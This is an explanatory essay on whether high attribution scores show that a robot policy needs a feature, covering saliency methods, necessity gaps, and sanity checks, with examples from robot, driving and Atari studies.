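# Whether high attribution to a feature shows that a robot policy needs it

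## What does it mean for a robot policy to use, rely on or need a feature?

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Most current policies for robot arms are neural networks that learn the rule from examples, and nobody can tell from their weights which parts of a camera image determine a movement. Attribution methods try to find out by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for its apparent importance to the output. Researchers often draw these scores over the image as a heatmap, or saliency map, and present it as evidence that a policy responds to the right things.

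Suppose a robot arm is instructed to put a cup on a plate, and there is a toy beside the plate. The arm succeeds, and the saliency map for that attempt is brightest on the toy. The map is consistent with three possibilities: the policy relies on the toy and would fail without it, the toy distracts the policy and the arm would do better without it, or removing the toy would not change the outcome.

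The scene is invented, but real experiments resemble it. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) had an arm put a carrot on a yellow plate with an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut nearby, and drew heatmaps of the regions that affected the policy. An irrelevant object can also stand out for an innocent reason. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a robot that steers its own gaze. During a task with a marker, it sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that had always been roughly straight ahead while the researchers collected training data. They call the pouch a sort of anchor, but watching the robot's gaze cannot show whether the arm would have failed without it.

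### How a policy turns images into movements

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) writes a policy as π(u | o), the probability of each action u given the robot's observation o. The state of the world includes the true position of a cup, but the observation contains only a camera image and some joint readings, from which the network must work out where the cup is. A policy that maps images to motor commands is called a visuomotor policy.

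Most such policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their commands from the recorded images. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, the network maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation and action (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*). That sum has no term for the cup, the plate or success. If the toy's position happens to help predict the demonstrator's movement, a network that uses it will fit the data better. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that imitation policies do learn such accidental correlations, including some with distractors, which are objects or regions that the task, as people describe it, does not require.

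Current policies usually predict an action chunk, a sequence of actions from a single observation. For example, Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on chunks of 20 actions. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy receives a new image, so changes in the scene cannot alter the movement until then.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a vision-language model and receive their task in words. A VLA cuts the image into small patches and turns both the patches and the words of the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network can process. The network is a transformer, which passes information between tokens layer by layer. The share that one token takes from another is called an attention weight. VLAs differ in how they produce movement. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenVLA, which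 generates actions one token at a time, with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that has a separate "action expert" for continuous motion.

A rollout is one attempt at a task, in which the policy acts, receives the resulting image and acts again until it succeeds or runs out of time. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out how much this differs from image classification, where a network just maps an image to a label. In a rollout, each action changes the next image. A small error can move the arm into a position the training data never covered, where the next error is larger. The policy can also correct a small error, for example by steering the arm back when the next image shows it slightly too far left. A feature's effect on one action therefore does not determine its effect on the outcome.

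### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "the policy uses the toy" can stand for any of these claims:

- The network encodes the toy: its internal activations carry information about it.
- An attribution method gives the toy a high score.
- Changing the toy changes the action.
- Removing the toy lowers the rate at which the task succeeds.

Evidence for encoding comes from a probe, a small model that researchers fit to predict a feature from the network's activations. In the linear form that *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes, the prediction is w·z + b, where z is the list of activations at one layer and w and b are the fitted numbers. If a probe predicts the toy's position on new images, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not act on it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction for both brains and machines,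 noting that an internal state can carry information relevant to a goal, in an easily readable format, and still play no causal role in behaviour.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a case of this in robot policies. They kept a simulated scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object. Linear probes recovered the newly named object from the activations with high accuracy, but the four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials.

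Establishing that a feature has a high score only requires running an attribution method and reporting which one was used. Some methods read attention weights and others use gradients or altered images, so the score depends on the method as well as the policy. In *DTP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed VLAs that attended heavily to patches outside the task area, and named these patches "distracting tokens". The name implies that the patches disturb the action, which attention weights alone do not show. Li and colleagues tested that separately by deleting the tokens.

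Testing the claim about the action requires an intervention that changes only the toy, and a comparison of the policy's actions before and after. Testing the claim about success requires many full rollouts, both with and without the toy.

### Success rate, action sensitivity and the necessity gap

Let J be the success rate, the probability that a rollout reaches a successful state before its time limit. J is defined for a given set of conditions C: the objects' starting positions, the camera, the lighting, the instruction and the time limit. An experimenter estimates J as the fraction of rollouts under C that succeed.

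Action sensitivity is the average distance between the actions that a policy produces with a feature intact and with the feature changed. Hancock and colleagues computed it by blurring one object in the image, drawing K action chunks from the original image and K from the blurred one, and averaging the differences:

S(f) = average over draws and time steps of ‖a − ã‖

Here a is an action from the original image and ã is the matching action from the altered one. They counted only the gripper's movement through space, so S is a length, and they treated an object as influential when S reached 2 millimetres. Many policies sample their actions at random, so two samples from the same image also differ, and S is hard to interpret without knowing its value for an unchanged image. S also doesn't measure the effect on the task. A difference of 2 millimetres hardly matters when putting a carrot on a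 plate, but several of Levine and colleagues' tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres.

The quantity that bears on need is the necessity gap:

N(f) = J(f present) − J(f removed), both under the same conditions C

A positive gap means that the policy succeeds more often with the feature than without it. If the gap exceeds a margin fixed in advance, the feature is necessary for success under C. A gap of zero means that removing the feature does not change the success rate under C, even if the feature has high attribution and strongly affects the arm's motion. A negative gap means that the feature lowers the success rate. Hancock and colleagues found negative gaps for distractor objects and changed backgrounds, which lowered success by up to 40 percent.

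Jiang and colleagues measured all of this with words as the feature. They ran π0.5 on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups, and counted success at the original task after replacing either the object nouns or the whole instruction. Replacing a word is not quite the same as removing it, but the subtraction works the same way. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| LIBERO group | Original instruction | Random nouns | Gap | Unrelated sentence | Gap |
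|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | −0.2 | 66.4% | 32.4 |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 1.6 | 64.9% | 33.3 |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 16.5 | 11.7% | 86.3 |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | −1.8 | 78.6% | 13.8 |

The policy hardly needs the right noun in three of the groups, but it does need it in the Goal group, where the tasks share one scene and only the instructions distinguish them. The two negative gaps are too small to be evidence of harm, because at success rates near 93 percent the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points even with 500 rollouts per condition.

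A component's role can change with the conditions, so a claim that a policy needs a feature should say where it applies. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the direct connection in π0.5 between the instruction and the action tokens, and counted how often the gripper closed on the requested object. In the original scenes it still did so in 199 of 200 episodes, so the connection could have added at most half a percentage point. When they moved the object to a new place, the cut raised the count from 29 to 64 of 200, so a connection that was dispensable in the original scenes had become a hindrance.

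A feature can also have a positive gap when the task does not require it. Shi and colleagues masked parts of the image during rollouts. Painting background over the target object lowered π0.5's average success by about 76 points. Masking the background also lowered average success for every model they tested, although a person would not say the job requires the background. Likewise, if the toy beside the plate had a positive gap, the policy would need the toy even though the task does not require it.

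### Necessary and sufficient

A feature is sufficient when supplying it is enough to produce the behaviour under stated conditions. The toy would be sufficient for the reach if the arm still moved to the usual spot when the plate was gone and only the toy remained. Testing sufficiency therefore means adding a feature rather than removing it, as a necessity test does. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe their cuts to attention as tests of necessity, and say that sufficiency is tested by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

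A feature can have either of the two properties without the other. If the toy and the plate each suffice to guide the arm, then removing either one leaves success intact and both have a gap of zero, even though the policy draws on both. Conversely, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π0.5 needs an object name in its instruction to start on a task, but that changing the name, with the scene fixed, did not measurably change where the gripper ended up. If so, a name is necessary for the attempt but not sufficient to direct it. With five other pairs of scene and request, Zhang and colleagues found that a new name usually did redirect π0.5, though to the place where the named object had stood in training. This disagreement is another reason to state the conditions with the claim.

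### Feature points in 2015

Before VLAs existed, researchers already drew conclusions about a task from pictures of what a network picked out. Levine and colleagues trained a PR2 robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, insert a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Their network reduced each image to 32 feature points, one per filter. Each filter produced a map of its response across the image, a softmax function turned the map into probabilities, and the average position under those probabilities gave the point. These points were the only information from the camera that reached the layers that computed the motor torques, which also received the robot's own configuration.

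Levine and colleagues overlaid the points on the camera images. Many lay on the target object and the robot's arm, "both clearly relevant to task execution". A second network, trained only to estimate the object's position, placed more of its points on the background. They took this difference to suggest that the policy had improved by learning features suited to its goal.

This is stronger evidence than most heatmaps offer, because everything the policy knew from the camera had to pass through the points. But judging the points "relevant" relies on what people know about hangers and bottles. The pictures do not show how much weight the later layers gave to any one point, or whether the hanger would have missed the rack without it. Levine and colleagues claimed only that the points were relevant, not that the policy needed them. They also guarded against accidental cues by wrapping the robot's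 left arm, which held the target during training, in cloth so that the policy could not learn to find the target by the arm's appearance.

A map with no points on a distractor doesn't measure how much the distractor lowers a policy's success rate. Levine and colleagues note in one caption that their bottle policy "correctly ignores the distractor bottle in the background". Yet the policy succeeded in 24 of 27 trials at the training positions and in 25 of 40 with clutter in view, a fall of 26 percentage points with a standard error of about ten. The policy can ignore a bottle in the background and still do worse with clutter, because clutter can sit right next to the target or cover part of it, and Levine and colleagues report poor performance in those cases.

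Researchers continue to draw this inference. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers on game-playing agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, but only three had further experimental support. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) treats saliency on the object and the gripper as a sign that the policy keeps its attention on meaningful cues. *WorldGuide* (2026) goes further and claims that attention maps with little weight on the background demonstrate "strong immunity" to visual distractors. Showing immunity requires comparing success rates with and without distractors, which attention maps don't measure.

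## What does an attribution score measure?

Brightness in a saliency map represents different quantities depending on the method. Most methods come from image classification, where a network computes a score F(x) for a class such as "cup" from an image x. The method then estimates each pixel xᵢ's share of that score or its effect on it. A robot policy outputs a movement, so researchers have to reduce the movement to a single number before applying these methods.

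### Reducing an action to one number

In the experiments in *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 predicted 16 actions at a time, each with seven joint angles and a gripper command, for a total of 128 numbers. The simplest way to get one score is to explain only part of the output. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) computed its heatmaps from the output for the gripper's (x, y) position. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) used the logit of the selected action, which is the network's raw score for that action before it is converted into a probability.

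Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, a method for adjusting VLAs without retraining, averaged the actions in a chunk into one vector u and measured its length along its own direction:

F = u · (u / ‖u‖), with the direction u / ‖u‖ held fixed

This number leaves out some influences. If a chunk moves the arm out and back, the average is close to zero. A slight sideways turn also leaves F almost unchanged, so an object that only affects how far the arm turns left or right can have a gradient of zero.

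Other researchers explain the policy's error rather than its action. *DynaFLIP* (2026) uses the negative squared error between the predicted action and the demonstrated one, and *PointMapPolicy* (2025) uses the loss of its diffusion model. The resulting maps show which regions affect how closely the policy matches its training target. With a squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error, so it is zero when the prediction exactly matches the demonstration, however much the policy used the image.

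Random sampling adds another difficulty. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced policies that turn random noise into an action and can represent distributions in which several distinct actions are likely. Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 also start from noise. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) ran a flow-matching policy in the same scene with different noise and got both successes and failures.

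Suppose a policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), so its average command is 0. If hiding the toy makes the arm drive straight ahead every time, the average is still 0, and a score based on averages does not detect the change. Comparing single samples can show a change where there is none, because two draws from the same image often differ. An experimenter can use the same noise for both images, but then the score holds only for that noise. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and assume that the policy has one dominant way of moving.

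### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, F(x) = w · x + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image it behaves approximately as if it were, with the gradient in place of w. The score of a pixel is therefore:

Gᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

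For colour images they took the largest value among the three channels. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. It does not measure how much the pixel contributed to the present output, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for that purpose. Removing a toy from the table also changes the image much more than a slight change to one pixel does.

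### Gradient times input

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score for contribution:

Cᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The difference from the plain gradient is easiest to see in a policy with one motor command and two inputs:

u = 0.5e + 0.1d

Here e is the distance left to the target and d is the position of a distractor, which stays at 4. The gradients are 0.5 for e and 0.1 for d in every situation. The products change as the arm approaches:

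| Distance e | Command u | Score of e | Score of d | Distractor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |

At the target, gradient times input attributes the whole command to the distractor, while the plain gradient still gives the distance a score five times as high. Both are correct about this policy, because the remaining command of 0.4 comes entirely from the distractor term, and a small change in e would still move the command five times as much as an equal change in d. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls scores like gradient times input global, because they describe an effect relative to a baseline, and scores like the plain gradient local.

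The baseline here is zero, which is an arbitrary position for a distractor. If the experimenter measured the distractor's position from its usual place, d would be 0 and the policy would become u = 0.5e + 0.1d + 0.4. The arm would receive the same commands, but the distractor's score would fall from 0.4 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made the baseline explicit. They also wanted to fix a flaw in plain gradients, which they illustrated with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of x. A gripper command can behave this way once it reaches "fully closed".

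Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the score for the flat function is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the linear policy above, the scores equal gradient times input when both baselines are zero.

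Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks, and advise checking that the network's output for it is near zero. With this baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for every black pixel, so a black gripper gets a score of zero however much it affects the output. The output check is also harder to apply to a robot. A command to move by some amount has a natural zero, but a policy that outputs joint angles has no angle that means "no action".

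Attribution scores can add up to the whole output and still give no credit to an input the output depends on. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the inputs. Yet setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Another method, which averages each input's effect over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

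They also set out requirements, or axioms, for attribution methods, including that an input the function does not depend on must score zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still lists this one.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of these maps, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) applied Grad-CAM to the probability of an agent's action, and *Perception Stitching* (2024) adapted it to robot actions. If Aᵏ is the k-th map and Z is its number of positions, the calculation has two steps:

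αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏ over all positions

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The weight αₖ is the average effect on F of raising map k slightly. The second step sums the maps using these weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A bright region is therefore one where the network detected patterns that raise F on average across the image. The result has the resolution of the feature maps, which is usually far coarser than the image.

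The ReLU makes sense for a classifier, where evidence against "cup" is often evidence for some other class. For a motor command, the sign indicates direction. If F is the gripper's sideways position, with right as positive, Grad-CAM erases the regions that shift F to the left. Swapping the sign convention would restore those regions and erase the others, though the robot would be the same.

### Blurring or covering part of the image

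Occlusion methods change the input and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image and observed a classifier's output. For a policy, a region's score can be its action sensitivity S(f), as in Hancock and colleagues' 2-millimetre test. Occlusion measures the effect of a large change, unlike the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny one. The result depends on the replacement, which may be a grey patch, a blur or the background colour. In the toy policy, replacing the distractor's position of 4 with 0 changes the command by 0.4, but replacing it with 5 changes the command by only 0.1. Atrey and colleagues add that such edits can produce images that the environment would never generate, and that the network's output for these images may be meaningless.

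A control helps separate the effect of hiding an object from the effect of damaging the image. Zhao and colleagues filled the target object with the image's average colour and measured the relative change in π0.5's activations at a late layer in its action expert. As controls, they hid the same number of scattered pixels and, separately, a background rectangle of similar area. Hiding the object changed the activations by 0.056, which was 1.8 times the larger of the two control effects. That larger control effect was therefore about 0.031, more than half of the change that an experimenter without controls would have attributed to the object.

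### Attention weights and attention rollout

In a transformer layer, every token j has a query vector qⱼ, and every token i has a key vector kᵢ. The attention weight is:

Aⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ · kₘ / √D)

where D is the length of the vectors. The weights for each token j sum to one. They give the size of each share but not its content. The amount that passes from token i is the weight multiplied by a third vector, the value of token i, and later layers may discard it.

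An attention map also depends on which tokens supply the weights. As a baseline for their own method, Zhang and colleagues added up the attention that each image patch received in the last layer of π0.5's vision encoder. This encoder processes the image before the instruction comes in, so the map for a given image is the same whether the instruction names the cup or the toy. It therefore cannot show what the policy used for one request rather than the other.

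Attention rollout combines the layers into one map. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, used it to find image regions that a VLA should examine more closely. At each layer they averaged the attention matrices, added the identity matrix I to account for the information that each token carries forward unchanged, and rescaled the rows to sum to one. They then multiplied the results for layers 1 to L:

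R = M̃ᴸ × … × M̃² × M̃¹, where M̃ = rescaled(I + average attention)

An action token's row in R gives the score of each image patch. Suppose that in each of two layers, an action token gives 0.4 of its attention to the toy's patch and 0.6 to itself, while the patch attends only to itself. Adding the identity matrix and rescaling makes the toy's share 0.2 per layer. Over two layers, its share becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The score is 0.36 whether the network uses the toy's information or cancels it out, because the calculation uses only the attention weights.

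*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the action's logit with respect to that weight and keeps the positive products. This makes the score depend on the action, but only through the gradient, which measures how the logit responds to very small changes in the weight.

A patch's position also doesn't reliably show what information it holds. Cui and colleagues found that VLA vision encoders reuse patches in plain background areas to store information about the whole image. High attention on an empty piece of table can therefore mean that the policy is reading information about the cup.

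Attention maps can also miss a change in how the policy processes an object. STAR alters the late layers of π0.5 so that they carry forward more of what earlier layers computed. After this change, hiding the target object had a larger effect on the activations (0.087, up from 0.056), but the share of attention on the object stayed nearly the same.

### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues designed the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) to measure the influence of image regions on a VLA's actions. It extends occlusion by hiding many regions at once, at random, and follows an earlier method for classifiers called RISE. For one camera frame, the procedure is:

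1. Run the policy on the original image to get the action a*.
2. Draw a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell independently gets the value 1 (keep) with probability p, and otherwise 0 (hide). Enlarge the mask to the size of the image.
3. Make a new image from the original where the mask is 1 and from a blurred copy where it is 0.
4. Run the policy on the new image and compute δ, the squared distance between the new action and a*.
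5. Add δ to the total of every hidden location.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N masks, then divide each total by N(1 − p), the expected number of masks that hide a given location.

As a formula, with mᵢₖ for the value of mask k at location i:

ISSᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] × Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) δₖ

To save time, Zhang and colleagues run this on some of the frames and interpolate the maps in between. They justify the squared distance with a result about Gaussian policies. If a policy's actions have a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread σ, the squared distance between two mean actions, divided by 2σ², equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The π0.5 model they tested generates actions by flow matching, so for that model the equality is at best approximate.

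They settled on N = 100 and p = 0.3. The algorithm defines p as the probability of keeping a location, which would mean the blur covers about 70 percent of the image. But their comparison of settings calls p the mask ratio, which would mean the blur covers about 30 percent.

One map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as a single prediction (0.079 seconds). Random masking requires fewer predictions than hiding each image token separately, which would take 768 for three cameras with 16 × 16 tokens each. It is still too slow to run alongside the robot, which needed a new prediction every 0.4 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for offline analysis.

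The printed algorithm also has a property that changes how one should read the map: a token that the policy ignores completely still scores above zero. Consider an image with two tokens, each hidden half the time. Hiding token 1 changes the action by a squared distance of 1, and token 2 has no effect. The four possible masks are equally likely:

| Mask | δ | Added to token 1 | Added to token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
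| Keep both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hide token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total divided by 4 × 0.5 | | 1 | 0.5 |

Token 2 gets 0.5 because half of the masks that hide it also hide token 1. The expected score of a token the policy ignores is the average of δ over all masks, so it rises with the policy's sensitivity to the rest of the image. This breaks the axiom that an ignored input must score zero. Subtracting from each token's score the average δ of the masks that keep it would fix this. Token 1 would then score 1 − 0 = 1, and token 2 would score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

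Zhang and colleagues describe ISS as a rise in risk relative to a baseline, but their printed estimator doesn't subtract one. They argue that ranking the tokens doesn't require it. This is true within one image, because subtracting the same constant from every score keeps their order, but it does change each score's share of the total. If only one of 49 grid cells matters and each cell is hidden half the time, the one that matters scores 1 and the other 48 score 0.5 each, so 96 percent of the total lies on cells that the policy ignores. The missing baseline therefore affects any summary based on cumulative score, including the Nuisance Mass Ratio as printed, which they use to measure influence from irrelevant regions.

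Some of the difference in scores between locations is due to chance. With 100 masks and a keep probability of 0.3, a location is hidden 70 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Step 6 divides by 70 whatever the actual count. Even if every mask changed the action by the same amount, the scores would vary by about 6.5 percent between locations.

### Heatmaps scaled to their own maximum

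Before drawing a heatmap, researchers often divide all its scores by the largest one:

hᵢ = sᵢ / maxⱼ sⱼ

Dividing the scores in each map by their maximum gives the brightest spot the value 1, unless all the scores are zero. Suppose a policy adds one thousandth of the toy policy's command to a constant 5 that comes from the joint readings. At e = 10, the image accounts for about a tenth of a percent of the total command. All the image scores are a thousand times smaller than the toy policy's, but dividing by the maximum cancels that factor, so the two heatmaps are identical.

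Scaling each frame separately also distorts changes over time. In the original toy policy, the distractor's gradient-times-input score stays at 0.4, but its brightness on a scaled heatmap rises from 0.08 when the target is 10 units away to 1 when the arm arrives. In a video of the heatmaps, the distractor would brighten even though only the target's score had changed. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* cautions that its per-step scaling shows relative attribution within each panel.

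Reporting a score as a share of the image's total has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues divided the gradient on the target object by the gradient on the whole image, and found a higher share with STAR on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks. They concluded that STAR makes the action more sensitive to the object. But the share also rises if the gradient on the rest of the image falls, so a higher share alone does not show that sensitivity to the object increased. Readers could tell a strong influence from a faint one if papers gave the unscaled maximum next to each map and used one colour scale for a whole rollout.

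## Does a high score show that the feature changes the action?

A high occlusion score means that the action changed when the experimenter hid an object, because the score measures that change. It doesn't show that the action would change if somebody took the object off the table, because covering the object with a grey patch produces a different image from removing it. Gradients measure the effect of only tiny changes to the pixels, and attention weights don't measure changes in the action at all, so both need separate evidence that the feature changes the action.

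Researchers often read more into attribution maps than the maps show. Zhao and colleagues introduce their gradient maps by asking whether the action relies more on the object's pixels, but their result is a higher local sensitivity to those pixels. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of small robot cars, warns that a plausible map "does not by itself guarantee successful control". It still treats its maps as a sign that the training method keeps the policy's choices tied to the parts of the road that matter. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers who study reinforcement-learning agents typically draw saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and judge them by eye.

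### Shifting and masking parts of the road

Two 2017 studies of self-driving cars tested whether features with high scores changed the steering. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) examined PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turned a road image into a steering command. Its saliency method averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer and multiplied these averages together, from the top layer down to the image. The method used neither the steering command nor the layers that computed it from the feature maps, so it could easily have highlighted things that had no effect on steering.

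To check, they divided each image into the salient pixels, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and everything else. They shifted one part sideways, kept the other in place, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient part changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest changed it much less.

This is good evidence that the salient part as a whole influenced the steering. But the maps highlighted lane markings, parked cars and grass at the roadside, and the test moved all the salient pixels in an image together. In images with lane markings, the markings alone could have caused the effect. The test also used single images, so it did not show whether a car would have left its lane.

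Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested regions one at a time. Their network gave each position in a 10 × 20 grid an attention weight and multiplied the features there by that weight before computing the steering. A position with a weight near zero could therefore contribute very little, but a high weight did not guarantee a large contribution. Kim and Canny expected some positions with high weights to contribute little. In their account, attention has to select every place that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers identify what is there.

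"Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention" describes a test that groups the areas of high attention into blobs, sets the pixels to zero in one blob at a time, and measures how much worse the network predicts the human driver's steering. Masking had no significant effect for 62 percent of the blobs in a dataset from the company Comma.ai and 58 percent in highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. Some of these blobs may still have mattered in combination. For example, if the left and right lane markings each suffice for steering, masking either one alone has little effect, so the procedure discards both.

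### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A saliency map can also look sensible for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, replacing those weights should change it.

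Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no training. An edge detector run on a robot's camera image would highlight the outlines of the cup, the plate and the gripper, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the policy uses them.

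For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so a black background scores zero whatever the weights are. A heatmap of absolute values leaves out the signs, so it doesn't show the drop in correlation. For a motor command, those signs would distinguish left from right.

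The test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used composite images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network.

A map can pass this check because it depends on the network's weights, yet still highlight the wrong region. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) say in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that such checks identify methods that do not work at all, but do not measure how well the others work. They ran the check on agents for four Atari games, using five methods that alter the image and run the network again. One of these, Noise Sensitivity, blurs a small region and records the change in the agent's output. Its maps depended less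 on the output layer's weights than plain occlusion's maps did, although the two methods are very similar. Running the network again therefore does not guarantee that a map is sensitive to everything the network has learned.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues studied what people infer from saliency maps of game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they surveyed, 40 went beyond describing the agent's focus to explain its behaviour. Three claims had further evidence. One group of researchers had looked at more runs of the game, and the others had altered the scene. In one altered scene, researchers added a pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent did not collect it, which supported the idea that it had memorised its route. Other claims are hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

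Blurring or covering pixels changes the image but not the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues changed the state itself, such as the position of the bricks, and let the game draw the new image. They used ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games that let experimenters set these details. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change other relevant things along with the intended one. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from the enemies.

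To make claims testable, they propose a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the robot from the first section, a claim of this form would be that the plate is salient, so the policy has learned to locate it, and so the arm will bring the cup to wherever the plate is. An experimenter can test this by moving the plate.

#### The tunnel in Breakout

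In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel the ball has opened through the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be salient too. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. Saliency on the tunnel fell when they moved it left and rose when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern.

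The saliency depended heavily on location, so high saliency on a tunnel in one frame is poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The experiment does not show that the agent lacks this habit, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the popular explanation does not hold for all tunnels, but this assumes that saliency reflects what the agent has learned, which is the assumption in question.

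#### The score display in Amidar

For an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, although playing well doesn't require reading the score. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, kept it fixed, or counted it down from 3,000. The agent's total reward changed in all four cases, usually because it died earlier, but the display's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern.

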